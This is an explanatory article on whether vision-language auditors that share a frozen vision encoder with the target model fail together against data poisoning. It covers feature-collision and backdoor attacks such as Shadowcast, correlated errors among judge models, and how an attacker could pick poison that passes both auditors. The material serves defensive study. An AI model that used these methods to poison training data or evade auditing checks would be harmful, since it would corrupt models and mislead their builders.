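# Vision-language auditors that share a vision encoder with the model they protect

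## How vision-language models read images, and how one is used to check another's training data

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption, an answer to a question about a photograph, or a transcription of a scanned page. Developers train these models on large collections of image-text pairs. Many of these pairs come from the web, where anyone can post an image with text, so an attacker can plant pairs that teach the model something false. Nobody can inspect millions of pairs by hand, so dataset builders have begun to use a second vision-language model to inspect them. This second model is called the auditor, and the model that will be trained on the pairs it approves is called the target model.

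The auditor and the target each contain a vision encoder, the network that turns an image into the feature vectors a language model takes as input, and they may share the same one. If they do, an image that exploits a weakness in that encoder could both corrupt the target's training and get past the auditor's check. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two safeguards fail on the same case from a shared cause.

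### From pixels to tokens

*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts. LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its code and training data are public. It combines an encoder called CLIP-ViT-L-336px, a small two-layer connector, and Vicuna, an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

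To process a photograph of a salad in a white bowl, the software scales it to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This gives 24 patches per side and 576 in all, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The patches then pass through 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In each layer, information moves between patches, so the output for a patch of lettuce also depends on the bowl around it. The encoder ends with a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, and these vectors are the image's features.

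The connector comes next. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, it was a single matrix:

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the features, $W$ the connector and $H_v$ the result. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network in place of $W$. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out, it turns each row of 1,024 numbers into a row of 5,120, the width of the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. The photograph has now become 576 visual tokens. The language model processes them together with the tokens of the user's question $X_q$ and generates the answer $X_a$ one token $x_i$ at a time:

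$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid H_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

The right-hand side contains no pixels, so two photographs with the same $Z_v$ would lead to the same answers, however different they looked to a person. A feature collision exploits this with an image that looks like one thing to people but has nearly the same encoder features as an image of something else.

The encoder turns each image patch from 588 numbers into 1,024, so its features have room for detail. The encoder's training determines which differences between images are large or small in those features.

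### How CLIP and SigLIP encoders learn

OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs, which the developers collected from the internet using 500,000 search queries. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch, giving over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 were real pairs. Training raised the similarity of the real pairs and lowered that of the others, so that each image would score higher with its own text than with any other text in the batch, and each text would score higher with its own image than with any other image.

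The similarity in question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. A high value between an image and a text means that CLIP treats the text as likely to accompany the image. A high value between two images means that the encoder treats them as alike, though a person might not.

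*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the loss. SigLIP classifies each combination of image $i$ and text $j$ as a real pair or not. With normalised vectors $x_i$ and $y_j$, a learned scale $t$ and a learned offset $b$, the score is $s_{ij} = t\,x_i \cdot y_j + b$, and the loss for the combination is $\log(1 + e^{-z_{ij}s_{ij}})$, where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 otherwise. Each combination's loss is independent of the others in the batch. The new loss uses less memory than CLIP's and did clearly better at batch sizes below about 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed at larger sizes.

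Both methods train the encoder to produce features that help match texts to images. Neither loss includes a term for robustness to tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. CLIP compares a text with a single vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses the grid of patch vectors from around the last layer. The image features behind a CLIP similarity score are therefore similar but not identical to the input to LLaVA's language model.

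### Tuning with a frozen encoder

A vision encoder and a language model that haven't been trained together cannot yet converse about an image. Visual instruction tuning adds this ability by training on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a good response. For the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues produced 158,000 such examples with a text-only version of GPT-4, which worked from captions and object coordinates without access to the images.

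Training ran in two stages. The first used 595,000 image-caption pairs and adjusted only the connector. The second used the instruction data and adjusted the connector and the language model together. The encoder was frozen, meaning its weights stayed fixed, in both stages. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of poisoning attacks, describes freezing the encoder as typical of visual instruction tuning and notes that LLaVA-1.5's official fine-tuning settings also freeze it.

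Builders most likely reuse a frozen encoder because training one takes so much computation. OpenAI's largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours on eight newer ones, with 558,000 pairs in the first stage and 665,000 in the second, and used an encoder already trained on CLIP's 400 million pairs. Builders don't always freeze the encoder. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* reports fine-tuning an entire model of the LLaVA-1.5 design. Ye and colleagues count freezing as a weakness of current tuning, since it leaves the encoder without robust defences against adversarial inputs.

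More importantly for auditing, if two teams use the same frozen encoder and prepare images in the same way, their models compute identical features for every picture, whatever language models they attach.

### An auditor at work

Suppose a training pair consists of the salad photograph, which shows no glass, and the sentence "A green salad in a white bowl beside a glass of milk". The auditor receives the image as visual tokens, the sentence as text, and a written instruction to rate how well the two agree. *Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a rubric that gives 5 to a perfectly faithful description, 4 to one with minor imprecision, and 2 or lower to one with any clear contradiction. The glass of milk is a contradiction, so a competent auditor returns 1 or 2. A short program then applies a rule, such as "keep at 3 or above", and discards the pair.

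This is a per-pair check, meaning the auditor judges each image-text pair on its own. The auditor gets all its information about the image through its encoder.

The rule varies between projects. For *CameraEditor* (2026), an image-editing system, the developers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B score before-and-after pictures from 0 to 10 and kept an example only if it reached the minimum score on all five criteria. They set the model's sampling temperature to zero to remove randomness from the scores. *Trust the Model* (2025) describes a cheaper auditor for image-text pairs. Google's Gemini first scored a set of pairs from 1 to 10 and gave reasons, and the developers then trained a compact Qwen2-VL model on those scores.

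The largest documented case is *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of 24 million samples and 17 million images assembled from more than 200 public sources. The team had models rate every question-and-answer turn from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rated whether answering depends on the image and how directly the question corresponds to the image's content, while a text-only model rated formatting and relevance. These criteria measure quality rather than tampering. The team published the ratings for others to use but did not filter the corpus by them, because aggressive filtering gave worse results in their experiments.

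Jia and colleagues filtered a set of 300,000 training examples, made up of 50,000 clean ones and 250,000 into whose text a language model had written subtle errors, such as an object that is not in the image or a causal claim that does not follow. Another model split each response into parts corresponding to logic, factual accuracy and agreement with the image, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored the example on each. They then trained Qwen2-VL-2B on the 10,000 examples with the highest average scores. The resulting model averaged 70.20 over six benchmarks, compared with 63.77 when trained on all 300,000 examples. Asking the same auditor for a single direct score gave 66.34, less than the 68.13 from ranking examples by the image-text similarity of BLIP-2, an older model, so a good part of the gain comes from how the auditor is asked to score.

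The auditor and target in that experiment both came from the Qwen family, so the team considered whether a Qwen auditor might pick data that happens to suit Qwen models. They repeated the training with InternVL2-2B, a model from a different family, and the advantage held. This addresses that objection but doesn't show whether the auditor and target share blind spots, because every defect in the benchmark was in the text and the images were unaltered. Other auditors, such as VDC, are designed to detect poisoned data. VDC's test results are covered later.

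### Which encoders are in use

All four of these projects chose a Qwen model as the auditor. The models that people train also seem to use only a few vision encoders. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) name LLaVA, VILA and CogVLM as models built on CLIP's vision encoder. Wiedmann and colleagues tested their corpus by training a small SmolVLM model with the SigLIP2 encoder, the successor to SigLIP, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) combines an encoder from the SigLIP family with Qwen3 language models.

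| Model | Year | Vision encoder | Initialised from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | CLIP |
| SmolVLM, 460M parameters, trained on FineVision | 2025 | SigLIP2-Base-512 | SigLIP family |
| "20/20" models | 2026 | SigLIP2 | SigLIP family |

This sample is small and includes no flagship release from a large laboratory. It shows that builders were still starting from these two families in 2026, but it is too small to show what share of the field they hold. New encoders do appear, and *TuringViT* (2026) presents one, but its developers still pre-train it in the CLIP style on images from public web collections.

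Two encoders from the same family are also less closely related than two with the same weights. The two CLIP encoders in the table are still very closely related, because OpenAI made the 336-pixel version by training ViT-L/14 for one additional epoch at the higher resolution. A CLIP encoder and a SigLIP2 encoder differ in training data and loss, and the extent to which they share weaknesses has to be measured.

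### Poison, and how to measure a filter

A poisoned pair is an image and a text that an attacker places in the training data to teach the target model something the attacker chooses. In a crude poisoned pair, the image and text do not match, such as a picture of junk food with a text about a nutritious meal. An auditor that checks whether the two agree has a fair chance of catching it. Xu and colleagues instead made matching pairs. They took a photograph of healthy food and wrote an accurate description that stresses how healthy it is. They then changed each colour value in the photograph by at most 8/255 of its range, so that the photograph's features moved towards those of junk food. A person sees nothing wrong with the pair, but the target model learns to call junk food healthy. In their experiments, where the clean training set had 3,500 pairs, as few as 50 poisoned pairs were enough.

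Some poison instead uses a backdoor trigger, a pattern in the input that makes the trained model behave as the attacker chose. The attacker adds a small patch of noise or a faint watermark to some training images and changes their captions to the desired target. After training, they add the same pattern to any image where they want the model to fail.

Tests of filters often use three measures. Poison recall is the share of poisoned pairs that a filter removes. The false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it removes. Attack success rate is measured on the trained model, as the share of test inputs on which that model does what the attacker wanted.

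Because poison is usually rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can discard far more clean pairs than poisoned ones. If a filter removes 40 of 50 poisoned pairs and 70 of 3,500 clean ones, its recall is 80 percent and its false-positive rate is 2 percent. Singh and colleagues cite earlier findings that poisoning 0.01 percent of the data is enough to put a backdoor into CLIP. In a million pairs, that is 100 poisoned ones. The same filter would catch 80 of them and discard nearly 20,000 clean pairs, about 250 for each poisoned pair caught. In the *Evian* benchmark, 92.3 percent of the clean examples scored 3.0 or more, so a filter that removed everything below 3.0 would have a false-positive rate of 7.7 percent. At that rate, a corpus the size of FineVision would lose about 1.8 million clean samples.

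A backdoored model can have higher ordinary accuracy than its repaired version, so the attack success rate has to be measured as well. One backdoored CLIP model that Singh and colleagues tested had an attack success rate of 99.2 percent and a clean accuracy of 57.5 percent. Their repair procedure reduced the attack success rate to 6.3 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, to 53.3 percent.

High recall also does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the effect on training depends on how many poisoned pairs remain. If an attacker plants 500 pairs and the filter has 90 percent recall, 50 still get through, as many as Xu and colleagues needed.

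## What it means for two checks to give independent evidence

A dataset builder whose auditor misses 50 of 500 poisoned pairs might add a second auditor. If the second also misses 10 percent of all 500, it could catch 45 of the 50 that the first missed, or none, depending on how many pairs both auditors miss. That number can't be worked out from their separate recall figures.

### Common-mode failure, weakness and agreement

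Two auditors missing the same problem is a common-mode failure only if the misses have a shared cause, such as a common encoder. Auditors can also fail together, or give the same verdict, for other reasons.

Two auditors that miss the same error may both be weak, without sharing a blind spot. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the outputs of other models and found that vision-language evaluators often missed them, in some cases more than half the time. If two auditors each miss half of the errors for unrelated reasons, a quarter of the errors will get past both, and adding another like them would reduce that to an eighth. If all three had the same blind spot, the third would add nothing, so a builder needs to know which problem they have before adding more auditors.

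Two auditors may also agree because both are right. If each judges 90 percent of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they give the same verdict on 82 percent of pairs, with both right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of a shared cause. The builder has to compare the auditors' errors, which requires a test set with known poisoned pairs.

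### How correlation changes what gets through

Suppose the builder records a 1 each time an auditor misses a poisoned pair and a 0 each time it catches one. If the miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two auditors' records, the share of poisoned pairs that pass both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The first term is the share that would pass both checks if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures the extra overlap between the misses. When both miss rates are 10 percent, the formula becomes $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

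| Correlation between misses | Pass both auditors | Survivors out of 500 | Chance that the second auditor misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 5 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 23 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 32 | 64% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 50 | 100% |

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, 50 planted pairs were enough for an attack. To get 50 past both auditors, an attacker would have to plant 5,000 pairs if the auditors' misses were independent, but about 780 if the misses had a correlation of 0.6.

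### Hard cases make separate checks fail together

Two auditors' misses can be correlated even if the auditors share no components and never influence each other, because some poisoned pairs are harder to catch than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the mathematics of this effect for N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output.

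Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it, which amounts to the difficulty of $x$. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use, whose distribution is $Q$, gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \int \theta(x)^2\, dQ = \bar\theta^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

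where $\bar\theta$ is the mean difficulty. The joint failure rate is thus the square of the mean plus the variance.

Suppose an auditor misses each poisoned pair with probability 0.01 for 90 percent of the pairs and 0.91 for the other 10 percent. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1, the same as before. If two auditors have these probabilities on the same pairs, they both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3 percent of the pairs, even though neither affects the other. The correlation between their misses is 0.81.

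Two checks fail independently overall only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate doesn't guarantee independence. In one of their illustrations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would reduce that rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but it reduces it by only about two. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, while five would be enough if failures were independent. They assumed the distribution of difficulty because no measurements were available.

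The formula describes the average pair drawn at random from a population. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair of programs could fail on entirely separate inputs and so do better than independence predicts. A builder who deliberately picks auditors with different weaknesses could therefore do better than the average pair. They also doubt that a single correlation coefficient can describe joint failure well, because the probability of joint failure varies from one input to another.

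### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

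Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on roughly 125 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

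Each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

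The failure counts also show how a correlation can mislead. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of these and 613 others. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59 because their failure rates differ, yet the Irvine program would have been no help on any input where the Virginia program failed.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, including Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs. The developers in that study removed 82 faults before accepting the programs,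 and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had not tested whether failures were statistically independent. Counting identical faults does not test this, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 simulated inputs, in which the developers used a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it, which included Kelly, also rejected independence. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result is strong evidence against the claim that a more disciplined process would have made the failures independent.

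Redundancy still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for the vote would have been about 0.000001. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

### Shared errors among language models

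Language models have more obvious reasons than separate programmers to make the same mistakes, because many have similar designs or come from the same developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar their mistakes are. A simple count of agreements would exaggerate the similarity of accurate models, since they agree whenever both are right. The researchers therefore started from an existing measure, error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

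$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. For the two auditors with a correlation of 0.6, both are right on 86.4 percent of poisoned pairs and both wrong on 6.4 percent, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.928. Chance alone would give 0.82. The result is (0.928 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.6, which equals the correlation because the auditors have the same miss rate.

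Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps this structure but also takes account of which wrong answer each model favours and how confidently. For each multiple-choice question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$. The expected agreement becomes

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot \text{mean}\!\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

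where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and $n$ is the number of options in a question. With four options and average probabilities of 0.9, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and a positive value means that they agree more often.

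Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in the same band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

The team also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arises because similar models also tend to be accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though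 the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. An auditor might be similarly lenient towards training text from a related model, though the study didn't test this. It also measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and did not establish that similarity causes the higher scores.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the first dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models agreed on 42.3 percent of joint errors, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed on 60 percent, compared with 33 percent by chance.

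In a regression on the first dataset, this agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs of models with the same developer and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. But the regression predicts roughly 40 percent agreement for a typical pair that shares neither, so most of the excess over chance has some other source. Choosing an auditor from a different company would remove only a small part of that excess.

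One pair in the second dataset was a Llama vision-language model and a text-only Llama model related to the language model inside it. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. Two vision-language auditors built on related language models could likewise share errors, even if their vision encoders differ.

These percentages don't translate directly into the joint miss rate of two auditors. An auditor that only keeps or discards pairs can be wrong about a poisoned pair only by keeping it, so two auditors that miss it give the same wrong answer. Their agreement on joint errors would be 100 percent even if such errors were rare. Studies of judge panels come closer to estimating the joint miss rate because they measure the correlation between errors.

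Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent judges with a formula from survey statistics:

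$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the mean correlation. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and at that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Sorting the items by human disagreement explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, but the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

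Other panels gave comparable results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two judges it examined differed only in their training seed, and their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A common origin thus increased the overlap in errors, but even near-copies often erred on different cases.

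No study of this kind seems to have compared vision-language judges by their vision encoder. The nearest counterpart, *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026), reports correlated errors in a panel of judges from seven vendors. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to choose the better answer. In 61.5 percent of the errors that Shu classified, the same judge also chose wrongly without the image. Some of this overlap would occur by chance because there were only two answers, but it suggests that many errors come from the language model and would remain with a different encoder.

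Measures of overall accuracy are less informative about whether judges share errors. *VisTW* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models in Traditional Chinese, averaged the scores of seven vision-language judges. The average correlated with human scores at 0.846, compared with 0.834 for the best single judge. The small gain could mean that the judges share many of their errors, or that one judge was much better than the rest.

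### Independence against an attacker

All of these correlations come from a fixed set or stream of cases. Eckhardt and Lee make this assumption explicit by drawing inputs at random from a distribution $Q$. An attacker can choose the inputs and so replace $Q$ with a distribution that suits them.

For a tenth of the poisoned pairs in the earlier example, each auditor had a 0.91 probability of missing the pair. If the attacker submits only pairs of this kind, 0.91², or 83 percent, will pass both auditors, ten times the 8.3 percent in the original mixture. The auditors' misses on these pairs are statistically independent because every pair is equally hard, but the second auditor still catches fewer than one in ten of the pairs that the first missed.

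Against an attacker, it is more useful to ask which poisoned pairs exist and how easily the attacker can find them. Let $W$ be the set of pairs that would work on the target model, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the sets that each auditor misses. The attacker needs pairs from

$$W \cap M_1 \cap M_2$$

Two checks give independent protection against an attacker who could find enough pairs that pass either check alone, but not enough that pass both, to change the target. Whether they do depends on the attacker's resources, such as copies of the encoders or the number of attempts they can make. It also depends more on the number of usable pairs than on their share. If an attacker can generate a million candidates and two auditors independently miss 10 percent each, 10,000 candidates pass both. If 50 working pairs are enough to change the target, the second check fails when at least 50 of those 10,000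 work on it.

The defender can also benefit from the requirement that a pair work on the target. For example, two auditors might have highly correlated misses on very blurred photographs. If the target learns nothing from such photographs, that overlap doesn't help the attacker.

Two auditors' misses can be almost uncorrelated on ordinary errors even if the auditors share a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Suppose each auditor misses 10 percent of ordinary caption errors, independently of the other, but one rare kind of altered image misleads both every time. If such images make up one in 10,000 test cases, they raise the measured correlation from 0 to about 0.001. No realistic test would detect that difference, but an attacker who knows about the images can use them exclusively. A benchmark with errors only in the text, such as the one Jia and colleagues built, would contain no such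 images.

This gap is especially likely if two auditors share a frozen encoder but use different language models. The language models may make different mistakes about captions, so the auditors' errors may have a low correlation even though both auditors receive identical features for every altered image. If the encoders differ, the result depends on transfer, meaning whether an image altered to mislead one encoder also misleads the other.

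Random tests can reveal joint failures, but they don't measure how often an attacker could cause them. Eight of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on only two inputs in a million, but anyone who knew those inputs could have submitted them repeatedly. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Against an attacker who can find such items, the panel gives less evidence than its 2.18 effective votes suggest, because every vote is wrong. To test two auditors against this kind of attacker, researchers would have to let an attacker with stated resources search for pairs that work on the target and pass both auditors, and then train the target on the pairs that pass.

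## What a shared encoder hides from the auditor, and what it reveals

According to one argument, a shared vision encoder, F, makes the target and the auditor fail together. On this view, the auditor receives the image only through F and the poison exploits a weakness in F, so the poison misleads the auditor as well as the target, and the auditor keeps the pair.

The premise about the auditor's knowledge is true of the standard design. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) makes a similar point, that systems using one set of features for images, text and other inputs (a shared embedding space) rely directly on the integrity of that space. The premise about the poison is true of only some attacks, since an attacker can also corrupt a model with images that F represents correctly.

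A bigger problem with the conclusion is that misreading the image doesn't by itself determine the auditor's verdict, because the auditor compares the image with a text. A misreading can make a mismatched pair look right or a matching pair look wrong. The outcome depends on what the image looks like to a person, where F places it, and what the text says.

In Xu and colleagues' terms, the original concept, O, is the thing the attacker wants the target to misdescribe, and the destination concept, D, is what the attacker wants the target to call it. In the attack that makes junk food sound healthy, O is junk food and D is healthy food.

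### Feature collision

Feature collision began as an attack on image classifiers. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) altered a photograph of one class so that its features resembled those of a chosen photograph from another class. The changes were small enough that people would still label the photograph correctly. For instance, a picture of a frog might have features like those of a particular airplane. Training on the picture with its correct label, "frog", moves the classifier's boundary so that this region of feature space, including the airplane, counts as frog.

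The attack was tested on a network that told dogs from fish, with every layer frozen except the last. In 1,099 runs, each targeting a different photograph, a single poisoned image succeeded every time. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The attacker's task was easy because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801) and could fit all of them.

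Shadowcast, the attack by Xu and colleagues, applies the same idea to vision-language models. Let $x_d$ be an ordinary photograph of D, $x_o$ a photograph of O, and $x_p$ the poisoned image. The poisoned image satisfies two conditions:

$$x_p \approx x_d \ \text{ in its pixels}, \qquad F(x_p) \approx F(x_o)$$

The attacker pairs $x_p$ with a truthful text about D, so a person finds nothing wrong. But during training the target receives features typical of O and learns to produce the text about D from them. Unaltered photographs of O have similar features, so the target later describes them as D.

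The team tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen encoder. In one labelling task, the attacker wanted the model to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden, and in another, to read a car's "check engine" light as the low-fuel light. The team tested each task on 200 new photographs of Trump or the "check engine" light, and counted an answer as a success if it gave the attacker's label and not the correct one. About 30 poisoned pairs among the 3,500 clean ones gave a success rate above 60 percent. With about 50, the rate was over 95 percent for the politicians and over 80 percent for the warning lights. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two general benchmarks, so a builder who ran only those tests would not have noticed the attack. The attack also worked, though less well, when the team made the poison with a different model, and it mostly survived image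 compression.

If the auditor also uses F, it receives features typical of O next to a text about D. It should reject the pair if its verdict follows from those features. An auditor whose encoder the alteration doesn't affect receives features typical of D next to the same text, so it should keep the poisoned pair. For feature collision, then, sharing the encoder helps the auditor detect the poison, contrary to the argument for shared failure.

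An example with two-dimensional features shows how this works. Let the first number measure resemblance to O and the second resemblance to D, so the text about D has the features (0, 1). The poisoned image has the features (0.95, 0.31) under F and (0.10, 0.995) under another encoder, G. The auditor calculates the cosine similarity between image and text and keeps the pair if the result is at least 0.5. All these vectors have a length of about 1, so the cosine is simply the dot product:

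$$\text{with } F:\; 0.95 \times 0 + 0.31 \times 1 = 0.31 \qquad \text{with } G:\; 0.10 \times 0 + 0.995 \times 1 = 0.995$$

The auditor that uses F rejects the pair, while the one that uses G keeps it. The attacker could raise the score under F by moving the image's features back towards D, but the features would then resemble O less, and the pair would teach the target less of what the attacker wants.

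The attacker faces a similar trade-off when trying to make the collision hold in several encoders. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a later poisoning attack, notes that plain feature collision tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the target's feature extractor. One remedy, described in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), is to create a collision in a set of models at once. This makes the poison more likely to work on an unknown target, but an auditor built on any encoder in that set could also find a mismatch. The best image for the attacker would collide in the target's encoder but not in any auditor's encoder.

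### Evidence on who detects a collision

Nobody seems to have published the direct test, in which a vision-language auditor with LLaVA-1.5's own encoder judges Shadowcast pairs, though several experiments come close. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a clean classifier, one not trained on the poison, would put the poisoned image in the class its features resemble rather than the one people see. A filter could therefore look for images whose features contradict their labels.

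Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built such a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a network on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then used that network to compute the features of every training image, including the poisoned ones, and found each image's 5,000 nearest neighbours in feature space. If the most common label among the neighbours differed from the image's own label, the filter removed the image. For example, a poisoned frog image with airplane features has mostly airplanes for neighbours, so the filter removes it. They then trained the same network further on the remaining images.

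The filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6 percent of the clean ones. Simpler filters using the same features caught far fewer. One that discarded the images farthest from the centre of their class caught 395, and one that looked for outliers within each class caught 168. The target's own features contained evidence of the poison, but how much a filter caught depended on how it used them. An important difference from vision-language auditing is that the first filter compared each image with thousands of others, whereas a per-pair auditor has only the image, the text and whatever it learned in training.

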